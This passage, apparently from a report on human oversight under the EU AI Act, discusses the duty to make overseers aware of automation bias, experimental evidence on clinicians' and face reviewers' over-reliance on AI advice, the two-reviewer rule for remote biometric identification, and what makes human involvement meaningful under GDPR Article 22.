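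Readers tend to expect more than the Act requires. VDE, for example, lists "Prevention of automation bias" among the things human oversight must ensure, which is a much more demanding duty.

The legislators left little evidence of why they chose the weaker verb. Laux and Ruschemeier traced the provision to the Commission's proposal of April 2021. They quote a Parliament opinion which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, referred to experiments, and called for safety by design and training "to overcome such automation bias". The final recitals omit this explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the wording may be modest because researchers are still uncertain about what causes the bias and how to remedy it. They found no reason why the Act names only this bias, although overseers are probably subject to others.

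Laux and Ruschemeier think point (b) requires more than a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, though they see a considerable risk that providers will treat such a paragraph as enough. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures had made overseers aware of the bias. They also interpret the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

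The argument for checking that overseers are aware of automation bias is strong, because a warning they never read does not enable them to do anything. Requiring a reduction in bias is more open to dispute. A provider might argue that the legislators could have required less bias but chose to require awareness, and that a duty backed by fines should not extend beyond its wording. However, Article 14(2) states that oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, and awareness that changes nothing does not serve that aim.

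A provider could also comply with a duty to reduce automation bias by having the software cast doubt on every output, and the recruiter might then reject good advice along with bad. Laux and Ruschemeier note that these errors would harm both the employer and the applicants whom the tool had assessed correctly. They suggest that the Act's exclusive focus on automation bias could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as the machine does not make the decision.

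### Whom the duty binds and how a breach could be proved

Article 14(4)(b) binds the provider, but automation bias appears at the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier list the causes that psychologists have identified, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability for results, workload, the difficulty of the task, the social environment and the design of the interface. The provider controls little of this beyond the interface.

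They therefore argue that the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that the employer must also enable its recruiter to stay aware of the bias, as far as the employer controls its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, and no court seems to have ruled on it. A harmonised standard could not settle the question, because the presumption of conformity does not extend to Article 26.

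Article 14(4)(b) applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not protect people who over-rely on other systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a system in an Annex III field poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system whatever the provider intended. They propose requiring providers to consider automation bias when they claim this exception.

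Proving a breach is difficult because awareness is a state of mind, although courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal law. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of the bias could serve as evidence that a provider or deployer failed to make overseers aware of it. But a single wrong decision rarely shows bias, because the recruiter could have made the same mistake without the tool. Psychologists infer bias from many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-enacting an employer's oversight for a court case would be slow and expensive. In recruitment, as discussed earlier, the right answer may also be unknown.

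Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable evidence of automation bias for now. A psychologist could examine what the employer told its overseers about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. If the log shows that a recruiter approved 60 scores at eight seconds each, she can't have read the files, but the log does not show why. She may have trusted the tool, or her manager may have demanded 60 files an hour. The provider's interface could be at fault in the first case and the employer in the second.

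Their main proposal, addressed to the standards committee, is that harmonised standards should contain a "state-of-research" clause. It would oblige providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They write that testing each oversight arrangement with people could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies want to impose that cost on every high-risk system. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

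Such a clause would keep a standard from being limited to what was known in 2026. It fits poorly with the Commission's request, though, because much of the evidence on over-reliance may be too experimental to count as the state of the art. Two assessors could also read the same studies and reach different conclusions, but the standard is supposed to contain objectively verifiable criteria. The committee could avoid this by reviewing the research itself every few years and turning the findings that have held up into fixed requirements.

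### What experiments found before language models

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at monitoring, because those who had it missed events it failed to announce and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. In a follow-up a year later, people made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

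*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

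Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, since the system was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The experiment also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help.

Other studies have found much less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence or none. The survey attributes this to online workers having little reason to check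 advice properly. This is plausible, but Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias in familiar work, so an assessor cannot assume that professionals are immune.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, shows that the size of the bias depends on how researchers count it. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and each estimate fell above or below a threshold of 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The paper divides 38 by 560 and reports a bias rate of about 7%, although more than half of the switches made the result worse. Time pressure did not change how often experts made these harmful switches, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The paper relies on descriptive statistics because the sample was small.

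### Trials with language-model assistants

Language models add fluent explanations to their advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this could make over-reliance more likely, but that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. Trials from 2025 and 2026 show how doctors respond when such a model is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Blinded assessors scored diagnostic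 reasoning at an average of 84.9% for doctors given the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% for those given the set with errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The average covers all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered the average in the affected cases by about 28 points. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the errors misled doctors or the doctors merely lacked good advice. It also had no untrained group, so although the 20-hour course did not make doctors immune to automation bias, it may still have helped.

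In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions unaided. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a language-model assistant that cited medical sources. They judged whether the sources supported the response and could then change their own answer.

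Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors changed 110 of 736 decisions from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Those 23 are only about 3% of all decisions, but CORA was right in most cases and so could not have misled the doctor. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors gave up their correct answer 17 times, or about 35%.

Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat sources as a safeguard in themselves. Doctors also adopted correct advice more often when they thought a source supported it, in 76.9% of cases compared with 34% when they did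 not.

The counts also imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, roughly five percentage points more than the doctors who used it. In 171 cases the doctors were initially wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the doctors still did not reach the right answer. They failed to benefit from correct advice far more often than they were misled by incorrect advice.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a plain diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often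 than those without AI. The plain diagnosis and the list brought no statistically clear improvement.

When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists shown a list of five suggestions agreed with the first one 80% of the time. Agreement was 30.6% with a plain diagnosis and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning did not make doctors better at resisting wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five gives an illusion of completeness, so that doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a plain diagnosis came at least partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant when they looked only at cases where all formats were right or all were wrong.

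All of these trials used written cases or exam-style questions, and none followed doctors over months of ordinary work. Reliance can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back.

### What countermeasures achieve

The most direct remedy is a warning, and the simplest kind is a general notice in the manual. None of these trials compared people who had and had not read such a notice. A warning about a particular output has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and,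 for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher on average than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the few randomised tests of a remedy, and the result is encouraging. But the trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure helped. Three other language models produced the traffic-light rating, so the light was also machine advice. If all three share the assistant's mistake, a green light will make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer. A provider that uses this method would need to test how often the light and the advice are both wrong.

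Training has weaker support, as Parasuraman and Manzey's review and the trial in Pakistan suggest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases that are known to be wrong, which at least exercises the skill an overseer needs, but it gives no results. AESIA's "forced error" mode uses the same idea. Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure over-reliance, and none of these trials tested whether practising on planted errors reduces over-reliance.

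Explanations sometimes help and sometimes do harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which may reconcile such results. If the ranking tool displays "no forklift licence found" beside a link to the page of the CV that lists certificates, the recruiter can check the claim in seconds. If it displays "weak overall fit", she would have to assess the whole application to check it.

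The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an error when they had a more favourable view of AI, and also when correcting it took extra effort. The finding about effort supports making a score as easy to reject as to accept.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but it may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues point to studies of diagnostic software in which early suggestions made doctors more accurate, while suggestions after they had formed a view made little difference. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, found improvement over conventional resources whether AI gave the first or second opinion, so the order may matter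 less with newer assistants.

Deciding first also takes time. A recruiter who assesses 500 applications a week before seeing any score saves no time by using the tool. She could instead decide first on one application in ten, chosen at random. That would keep her in practice, and the employer could compare her first and final judgements to see how often the score led her to abandon a sound decision.

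### How a test for automation bias could work

The following figures are invented. A tool sorts applications into "invite" and "reject" and is right nine times in ten. Recruiters who work without it are right in 75% of cases. When they see correct advice they are right in 90% of cases, and when they see wrong advice in 55%. With the tool, their overall accuracy is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%.

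This is 11.5 points better than the recruiters alone and 3.5 points worse than the tool alone. The table gives the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 applications, assuming that recruiters without the tool do equally well on both groups of cases.

| | Where the tool is right (900) | Where the tool is wrong (100) | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Recruiters alone | 225 | 25 | 250 |
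| Recruiters with the tool | 90 | 45 | 135 |

Automation bias increases the number of wrong decisions from 25 to 45 in the cases where the tool is wrong, but the tool prevents 135 wrong decisions in the other cases. Recruiters with the tool make fewer errors than recruiters alone if its advice is right more than about 57% of the time. They make fewer errors than the tool alone only if its advice is right less than about 85% of the time.

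Overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use by itself, because if the standard set only a minimum for it, the easiest way to score well would be to accept everything. A recruiter who approves every output without reading it reaches 90%, which is better than her careful colleagues, but her oversight is worthless because she corrects none of the 100 errors.

A standard could limit how much accuracy recruiters lose when the tool's advice is wrong, which is 20 points here (75% minus 55%). This loss measures the bias directly, but a provider could meet the limit by making recruiters distrust the tool. Suppose a redesign full of warnings raises their accuracy to 70% when the advice is wrong and lowers it to 80% when the advice is correct. The loss shrinks to 5 points, but overall accuracy drops to 79%, and recruiters make 210 wrong decisions per 1,000 instead of 135.

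A sensible standard would require both that people decide better overall with the system than without it, and that wrong advice not reduce their accuracy by more than a stated amount. The original design easily meets the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on the limit. Those 20 extra wrong decisions fall on applicants whom the recruiters would have judged correctly without the tool, while other applicants benefit. Deciding how many such losses are acceptable in exchange for the gains is a value judgement. The average also doesn't show which applicants are harmed. If the tool's errors are concentrated among applicants with career breaks, the losses are too, and the provider should report the figure for that group separately.

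For the test, the provider could collect applications with a known right answer, if necessary by planting faults that everyone would accept as errors. One group of recruiters would assess them without the tool, and another with the tool's advice, which would be wrong for about one in ten. Both groups need the same applications because the tool may fail mainly on difficult cases. If recruiters alone are right in only 60% of those cases, wrong advice has lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, not 20.

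Detecting a fall from 75% to 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 85 judgements in each group on cases where the tool is wrong. The group with advice would need to review about 850 applications to reach that number. At five minutes each, this would take 71 hours, or a little over seven hours for each of ten recruiters. The real number is somewhat higher because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Detecting a fall of only 10 points would take about 325 judgements in each group, which small providers would find expensive.

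Chanda and colleagues used a design in which each participant answers first without advice and then with it. This design needs fewer participants and shows whether someone abandoned a correct answer. But deciding first reduces over-reliance, so the design would probably underestimate the bias in a product that displays its score immediately. The test should present the advice the same way the product does.

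Testing should also cover errors of omission, because users who reject a tool's false alerts could still overlook problems it misses. For a tool that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans, the provider would include scans with bleeds that the tool has passed as normal, and compare how many of those bleeds radiologists find with and without the tool.

### The draft's clauses on awareness and testing

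Clause 5.5 of prEN 18229-3, "Automation bias and human factors", has two parts, "Awareness of automation bias" (5.5.1) and "Testing for automation bias" (5.5.2). In DIN's published table of contents, both parts and the next clause, on interpreting outputs, begin on page 21, so the two parts together take up less than a page, while the requirements for biometric identification run over three pages. The table of contents does not include the text of either part, so it is unclear whether the testing clause is a requirement or a recommendation.

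The heading on testing matters because Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness. A clause requiring providers to test would follow Laux and Ruschemeier's view that somebody has to find out whether the measures work. Its effect would depend on what counts as a test. An assessor could accept a quiz in which overseers define automation bias, an expert review of the interface, or an experiment with planted errors. The quiz would fit the wording of point (b) best but reveal the least about how recruiters behave.

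Awareness has no agreed measure either. Langer and colleagues call it an open challenge to define when overseers recognise automation bias. In recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns point (b) into questions for an assessment. The questions cover which design choices reduce the bias, what information the overseer receives, whether the interface supports oversight, and whether overseers know how the bias could affect applicants, for example by exposing them to illegal discrimination. A provider could answer all of these questions well without observing any recruiters at work.

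A short clause could require the provider to report users' accuracy without the system, with correct advice and with wrong advice, and to state who took part in the test and how often the advice was wrong. Two assessors could verify those figures independently, as the Commission's request demands, and the clause would not have to prescribe a remedy on which researchers disagree. The standards for each sector could set the acceptable loss of accuracy, as long as the provider had to publish its measured figures in the instructions for use. A hospital could then see, before buying a tool, how often radiologists like its own missed a bleed because the software had marked the scan as normal.

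## Two separate reviewers for remote biometric identification

As Griesel and Matschak point out, the AI Act does not specify how many qualified people a deployer has to assign to oversight. However, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to have "separately verified and confirmed" a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Clause 5.8 of prEN 18229-3 is devoted to such systems.

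### Which systems the rule covers

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily features with a reference database. The legislators' definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 17*, covers both live systems and those that search recordings later. It excludes verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when unlocking a phone.

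Two examples from the European Commission show where the two-reviewer rule in Article 14(5) applies. The rule covers a club that films the crowd with cameras in the stadium walls and searches a database for the faces after a fight. It does not cover a camera at the entrance that checks each visitor against a list of banned fans, because visitors step in front of that camera themselves. A wrong match at the entrance can therefore keep an innocent fan out of the game without a second person having to check it.

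The Commission's examples also include software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Read literally, paragraph 5 would require two archivists to confirm a politician's identity before the broadcaster acts on the match, perhaps before it labels the clip. Paragraph 5 lacks the words "as appropriate and proportionate" that qualify paragraph 4.

AESIA adds some confusion by reserving "identification" for comparisons with a whole population and using "recognition" for comparisons with a limited group. The AI Act's definition sets no minimum database size, so a club with only 300 people on its list may still fall under the rule.

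### The exception for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police are therefore exempt only where such a law applies, which may vary between member states. A provider that sells to police forces in two countries may need a product that enforces the second check in one and lets the force switch it off in the other. A standard can specify who may switch off the check, but it cannot determine whether national law allows this.

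The exception removes only the second check, so the rest of Article 14 still applies. Police face a separate ban on real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, which has its own exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only if the system is remote, works in real time, operates in such a space and is used for law enforcement. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage.

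The argument for the exception is speed, since a police force looking for an abducted child at night may have only one trained officer on duty. The argument against it is that legislators required two reviewers because of the serious consequences of an incorrect match, which are rarely more serious than in policing and asylum. There is no comparable exception for a broadcaster searching its archive.

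### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose the club's system returns 200 matches after the fight, 100 correct and 100 incorrect. Each reviewer compares the two photographs in each match and confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the incorrect ones. These figures are invented.

If the club acts only when both confirm, and their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the false matches get through and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the true ones survive. If the second reviewer simply follows the first half the time, the share of false matches that get through is

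0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%.

| Arrangement | False matches confirmed, of 100 | True matches confirmed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 90 |
| Two independent reviewers | 4 | 81 |
| Two, the second follows half the time | 12 | 85.5 |
| Three independent reviewers, all must confirm | 0.8 | 73 |
| Three independent reviewers, any two must confirm | 10.4 | 97 |

With a second independent reviewer, the club protects 16 more innocent people but misses 9 more offenders. A single reviewer could also protect those 16 by being stricter, but would miss more offenders, because a second reviewer adds information as well as caution. On the bell-curve model used earlier for the recruiter, a single reviewer who confirmed only 4% of false matches would confirm only about 65% of true ones.

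Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some strangers look alike to everyone. Suppose a quarter of the false matches are lookalikes that fool each reviewer half the time, while the rest fool each reviewer 10% of the time. Each reviewer then confirms 20% of false matches overall, but both confirm 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 7% of them, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

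The last row of the table shows a gap in Article 14(5), which requires two confirmations but does not mention rejections. A club that shows a match to a third person whenever the first two disagree can still get two confirmations, but it lets through more than twice as many false matches as a club that accepts the first rejection. If it asked ten people and needed only two to confirm, about 62% of false matches would get through. A standard could close the gap by making any rejection final or by requiring the deployer to fix the number of reviewers in advance.

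### How well people check face matches

In 2018 and 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London. The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers dismissed 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom only 8 were the person on the watchlist. Even if every match they dismissed was wrong, the officers accepted 14 of 30 false matches, or 47%. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both accept about 22% of false matches. Face recognition software has become far more accurate since these trials, but people may not have become better at checking its matches.

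The most direct recent evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), which tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of strangers whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's result. Volunteers accepted as genuine 8.5% of the false matches that passed only the algorithms' loosest settings and 21% of those that passed the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

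The researchers chose the hardest pairs in each group, so reviewers should do better in everyday use, but they also used clean, passport-style photographs, and surveillance images are usually worse. The high share of different-person pairs may also have made volunteers too ready to answer "different". If the rates held and errors were independent, requiring two reviewers at the strictest setting would protect innocent people by letting through about 4% of false matches, but it would confirm only 45% of true ones.

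Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings make oversight harder and so increase risk in uses such as policing. Oversight does get harder, and a single reviewer would accept a larger share of the false matches, but she would accept far fewer in total, so far fewer people would be harmed. In a million comparisons between strangers, the loosest group would contain about 900 false matches, of which she would accept about 77. The strictest group would contain about 9, of which she would accept about 2.

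In a real control room, reviewers also know what the system has concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate face pairs on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Some saw a label with an earlier verdict, attributed to either a computer or a person. The label moved ratings by a full step. Volunteers were no worse at telling faces apart, but the label shifted the point at which they called a pair the same. The effect was equally strong for both sources, although volunteers trusted computers more than people. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has confirmed a match is therefore subject to much the same influence as one who sees the algorithm's answer. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's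 influence grows when masks hide part of the face.

Having people decide before they see the system's answer does not stop that answer from influencing them. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to view each pair of photographs. Participants recorded a judgement, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below that of the system alone. On pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% relative to their first answers. People who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been certain. The photographs disappeared before participants gave their final answers, so they could not look again, as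 a reviewer with the images still on screen could.

False matches may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite earlier work by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatched pairs when only one pair in ten was a mismatch, and 25% when half were. Two independent reviewers would let through about 25% of mismatches in the first case and about 6% in the second. When a system is nearly always right, a second reviewer is therefore less useful than the arithmetic with 20% suggests.

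### What the standard has to define

In the table of contents published by DIN, clause 5.8 has five headings, and each corresponds to a decision that Article 14(5) leaves open.

"Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" suggests that the product itself should withhold a match until it has been reviewed. AESIA instead treats the double check as a procedure in the deployer's governance, which staff in a busy control room can skip. A technical lock raises the question of what counts as acting on a match, since the club has already acted if a steward follows a fan through the crowd while the reviewers are still looking. One solution would be to show reviewers only the two photographs and release the name and location after the second confirmation. Reviewers would then also not learn that the person is listed as violent, which has no bearing on whether the faces match.

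Under "Review process and interface requirements", the committee also has to consider what else appears on the screen. Mueller and colleagues compared a similarity score with a bare "match" or "mismatch" verdict, using a system that was always right. People were equally accurate with both, but the bare verdict made them more likely to answer "match" and made them overconfident on difficult pairs. That is a reason to prefer the score, but because the system made no errors, the experiment could not show which display helps people catch them.

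"Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" concerns the word "separately". The legislators' explanation, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and to include the system's operator. The arithmetic depends on neither reviewer seeing the other's answer before giving her own. If the club sends the second reviewer only the 110 matches that the first has confirmed, it saves 90 reviews, or four and a half hours at three minutes each, but she knows that a colleague said yes to every match she receives. The club could mix in some rejected matches without telling her which they are, or pay for both to review all 200.

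Even then, both reviewers know that the system proposed every pair. Planted pairs of strangers would weaken this cue and make mismatches more common. AESIA's objection to deliberate errors in live use applies here too. The software could partly address it by removing the planted pairs before it releases any result, though a fault in that step would lead to a random person being accused.

The fourth heading is "Documentation requirements". According to the recital, automatic log entries for the separate checks could be enough, since the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Two entries show only that two accounts clicked "confirm". They would be more useful if they also recorded how long each person spent, what each could see and which matches each rejected. An auditor could then look for signs that one reviewer copied the other. On the figures above, two independent reviewers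 would agree on 75% of the 200 matches, but they would agree on 87.5% if one followed the other half the time. Lookalikes also raise agreement, so a high figure is a reason to investigate but does not prove copying.

Years in the job are a poor measure for "Manual reviewer competency requirements". Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers matched faces no better than untrained people, while forensic facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, did reliably better. A deployer would learn more from a short test with known answers than from a job title. Testing reviewers may also help more than adding more of them. Two reviewers who each confirm 95% of true matches and 10% of false ones would both confirm 90% of the true matches and only 1% of the false ones.

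Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers' error rates varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy. A provider could therefore measure how well people catch each algorithm's mistakes before choosing one.

### Whether two is the right number

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required confirmation by at least two people. The member states' position of December 2022 added the word "separately" and the exception for police, migration, border control and asylum. Police use of biometric surveillance was one of the largest obstacles in the negotiations of December 2023, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The exception looks much more like a political compromise than the two-person requirement does.

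Neither looks like an engineering finding. The recital explains why a second person is necessary but gives no error rate. An engineer would set a tolerable share of false matches, measure the reviewers' accuracy and calculate how many reviewers are needed. If the limit were 1%, two of the volunteers in Edakoth's study would be enough at the loosest setting (0.7%), but the strictest would require three (0.9%). Three would confirm only about 30% of the true matches, though, so the club might prefer to train two people better. The limit depends on how legislators weigh spoiling an innocent fan's evening against letting an offender escape.

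Requiring a fixed number of reviewers still has advantages. An inspector can check it without statistics, and a dishonest guard cannot accuse somebody alone. Each reviewer may relax because a colleague is checking too, but if their errors are independent, two still stop more false matches than one careful reviewer as long as each wrongly confirms fewer than about 45% of them. The London officers wrongly confirmed slightly more than that, even on the most favourable reading of their record.

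## When human involvement counts as meaningful

An inspector can easily check that two people clicked "confirm" on a match, but not that either of them judged it. Data protection authorities have dealt with the same difficulty for years. The word "meaningful" comes from their practice, where it separates a person who takes part in a decision from one who only approves a machine's result. Campaigners and governments have also argued over "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. The two words are easy to confuse, partly because the same click by a recruiter may have to satisfy both the AI Act and data protection law.

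### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical case is software rejecting a job application with no person involved. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

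Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer whose software rejects applicants could claim that the article does not apply if a clerk clicks "OK" under each list. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this argument in joint guidelines. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish authority, AEPD, oversight of the decision has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

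This test binds the organisation that decides how to use the personal data, such as the employer in the recruitment example. Using a ranking tool that conforms to the oversight standard therefore creates no presumption that the employer complies with the GDPR. The test under Article 22 also applies to each decision separately, so a recruiter's ability to oversee the tool, which matters under Article 14, does not establish that somebody took part in rejecting a particular applicant.

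### Credit scores and ride-hailing drivers

SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on the score, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Without this rule, the agency could claim that it only supplies a number and decides nothing, while the bank could not explain a number it had not calculated.

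The same reasoning could apply to recruitment. Suppose 500 people apply and the tool shows the recruiter only the top 20, whose applications she reads carefully. Her involvement in those 20 cases is real, but she has no part in the other 480, whose outcome the ranking determined before she saw any applications. An employer could accurately say that she reviews the shortlist, but that description would omit most of the applicants.

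The best-known rulings on token review come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. In one of them, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, software looked for signs of fraud, and Uber deactivated an account only after two employees of its risk team had agreed. The first court accepted this as human involvement.

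The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber claimed that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. However, nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side, and the court had no examples or figures showing that a conversation with a driver had influenced the final decision. Uber could say who its reviewers were and how many had to agree, but it lost because it couldn't prove what they did. A deployer whose log shows only two confirmations of a biometric match might be in the same position.

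The rulings concerned drivers' requests for information about how the companies' algorithms treated them, a narrower matter than headlines about "robo-firing" suggest. The court largely granted those requests, as *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains. In the deactivation case, it found a breach of Article 15, the right of access, for three of the four drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Whether a person had meaningfully taken part in a decision mattered because drivers can claim an explanation of the logic involved only for automated decisions.

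In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. It found that between 2018 and 2022 software had deactivated drivers' accounts by itself, temporarily on suspicion of fraud and permanently after persistently low ratings, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The case began with a complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

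Uber told the Associated Press that it would appeal, that the policies had ended years ago and that it now has human reviews (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). According to Newsbeast's Greek report *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, Uber also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

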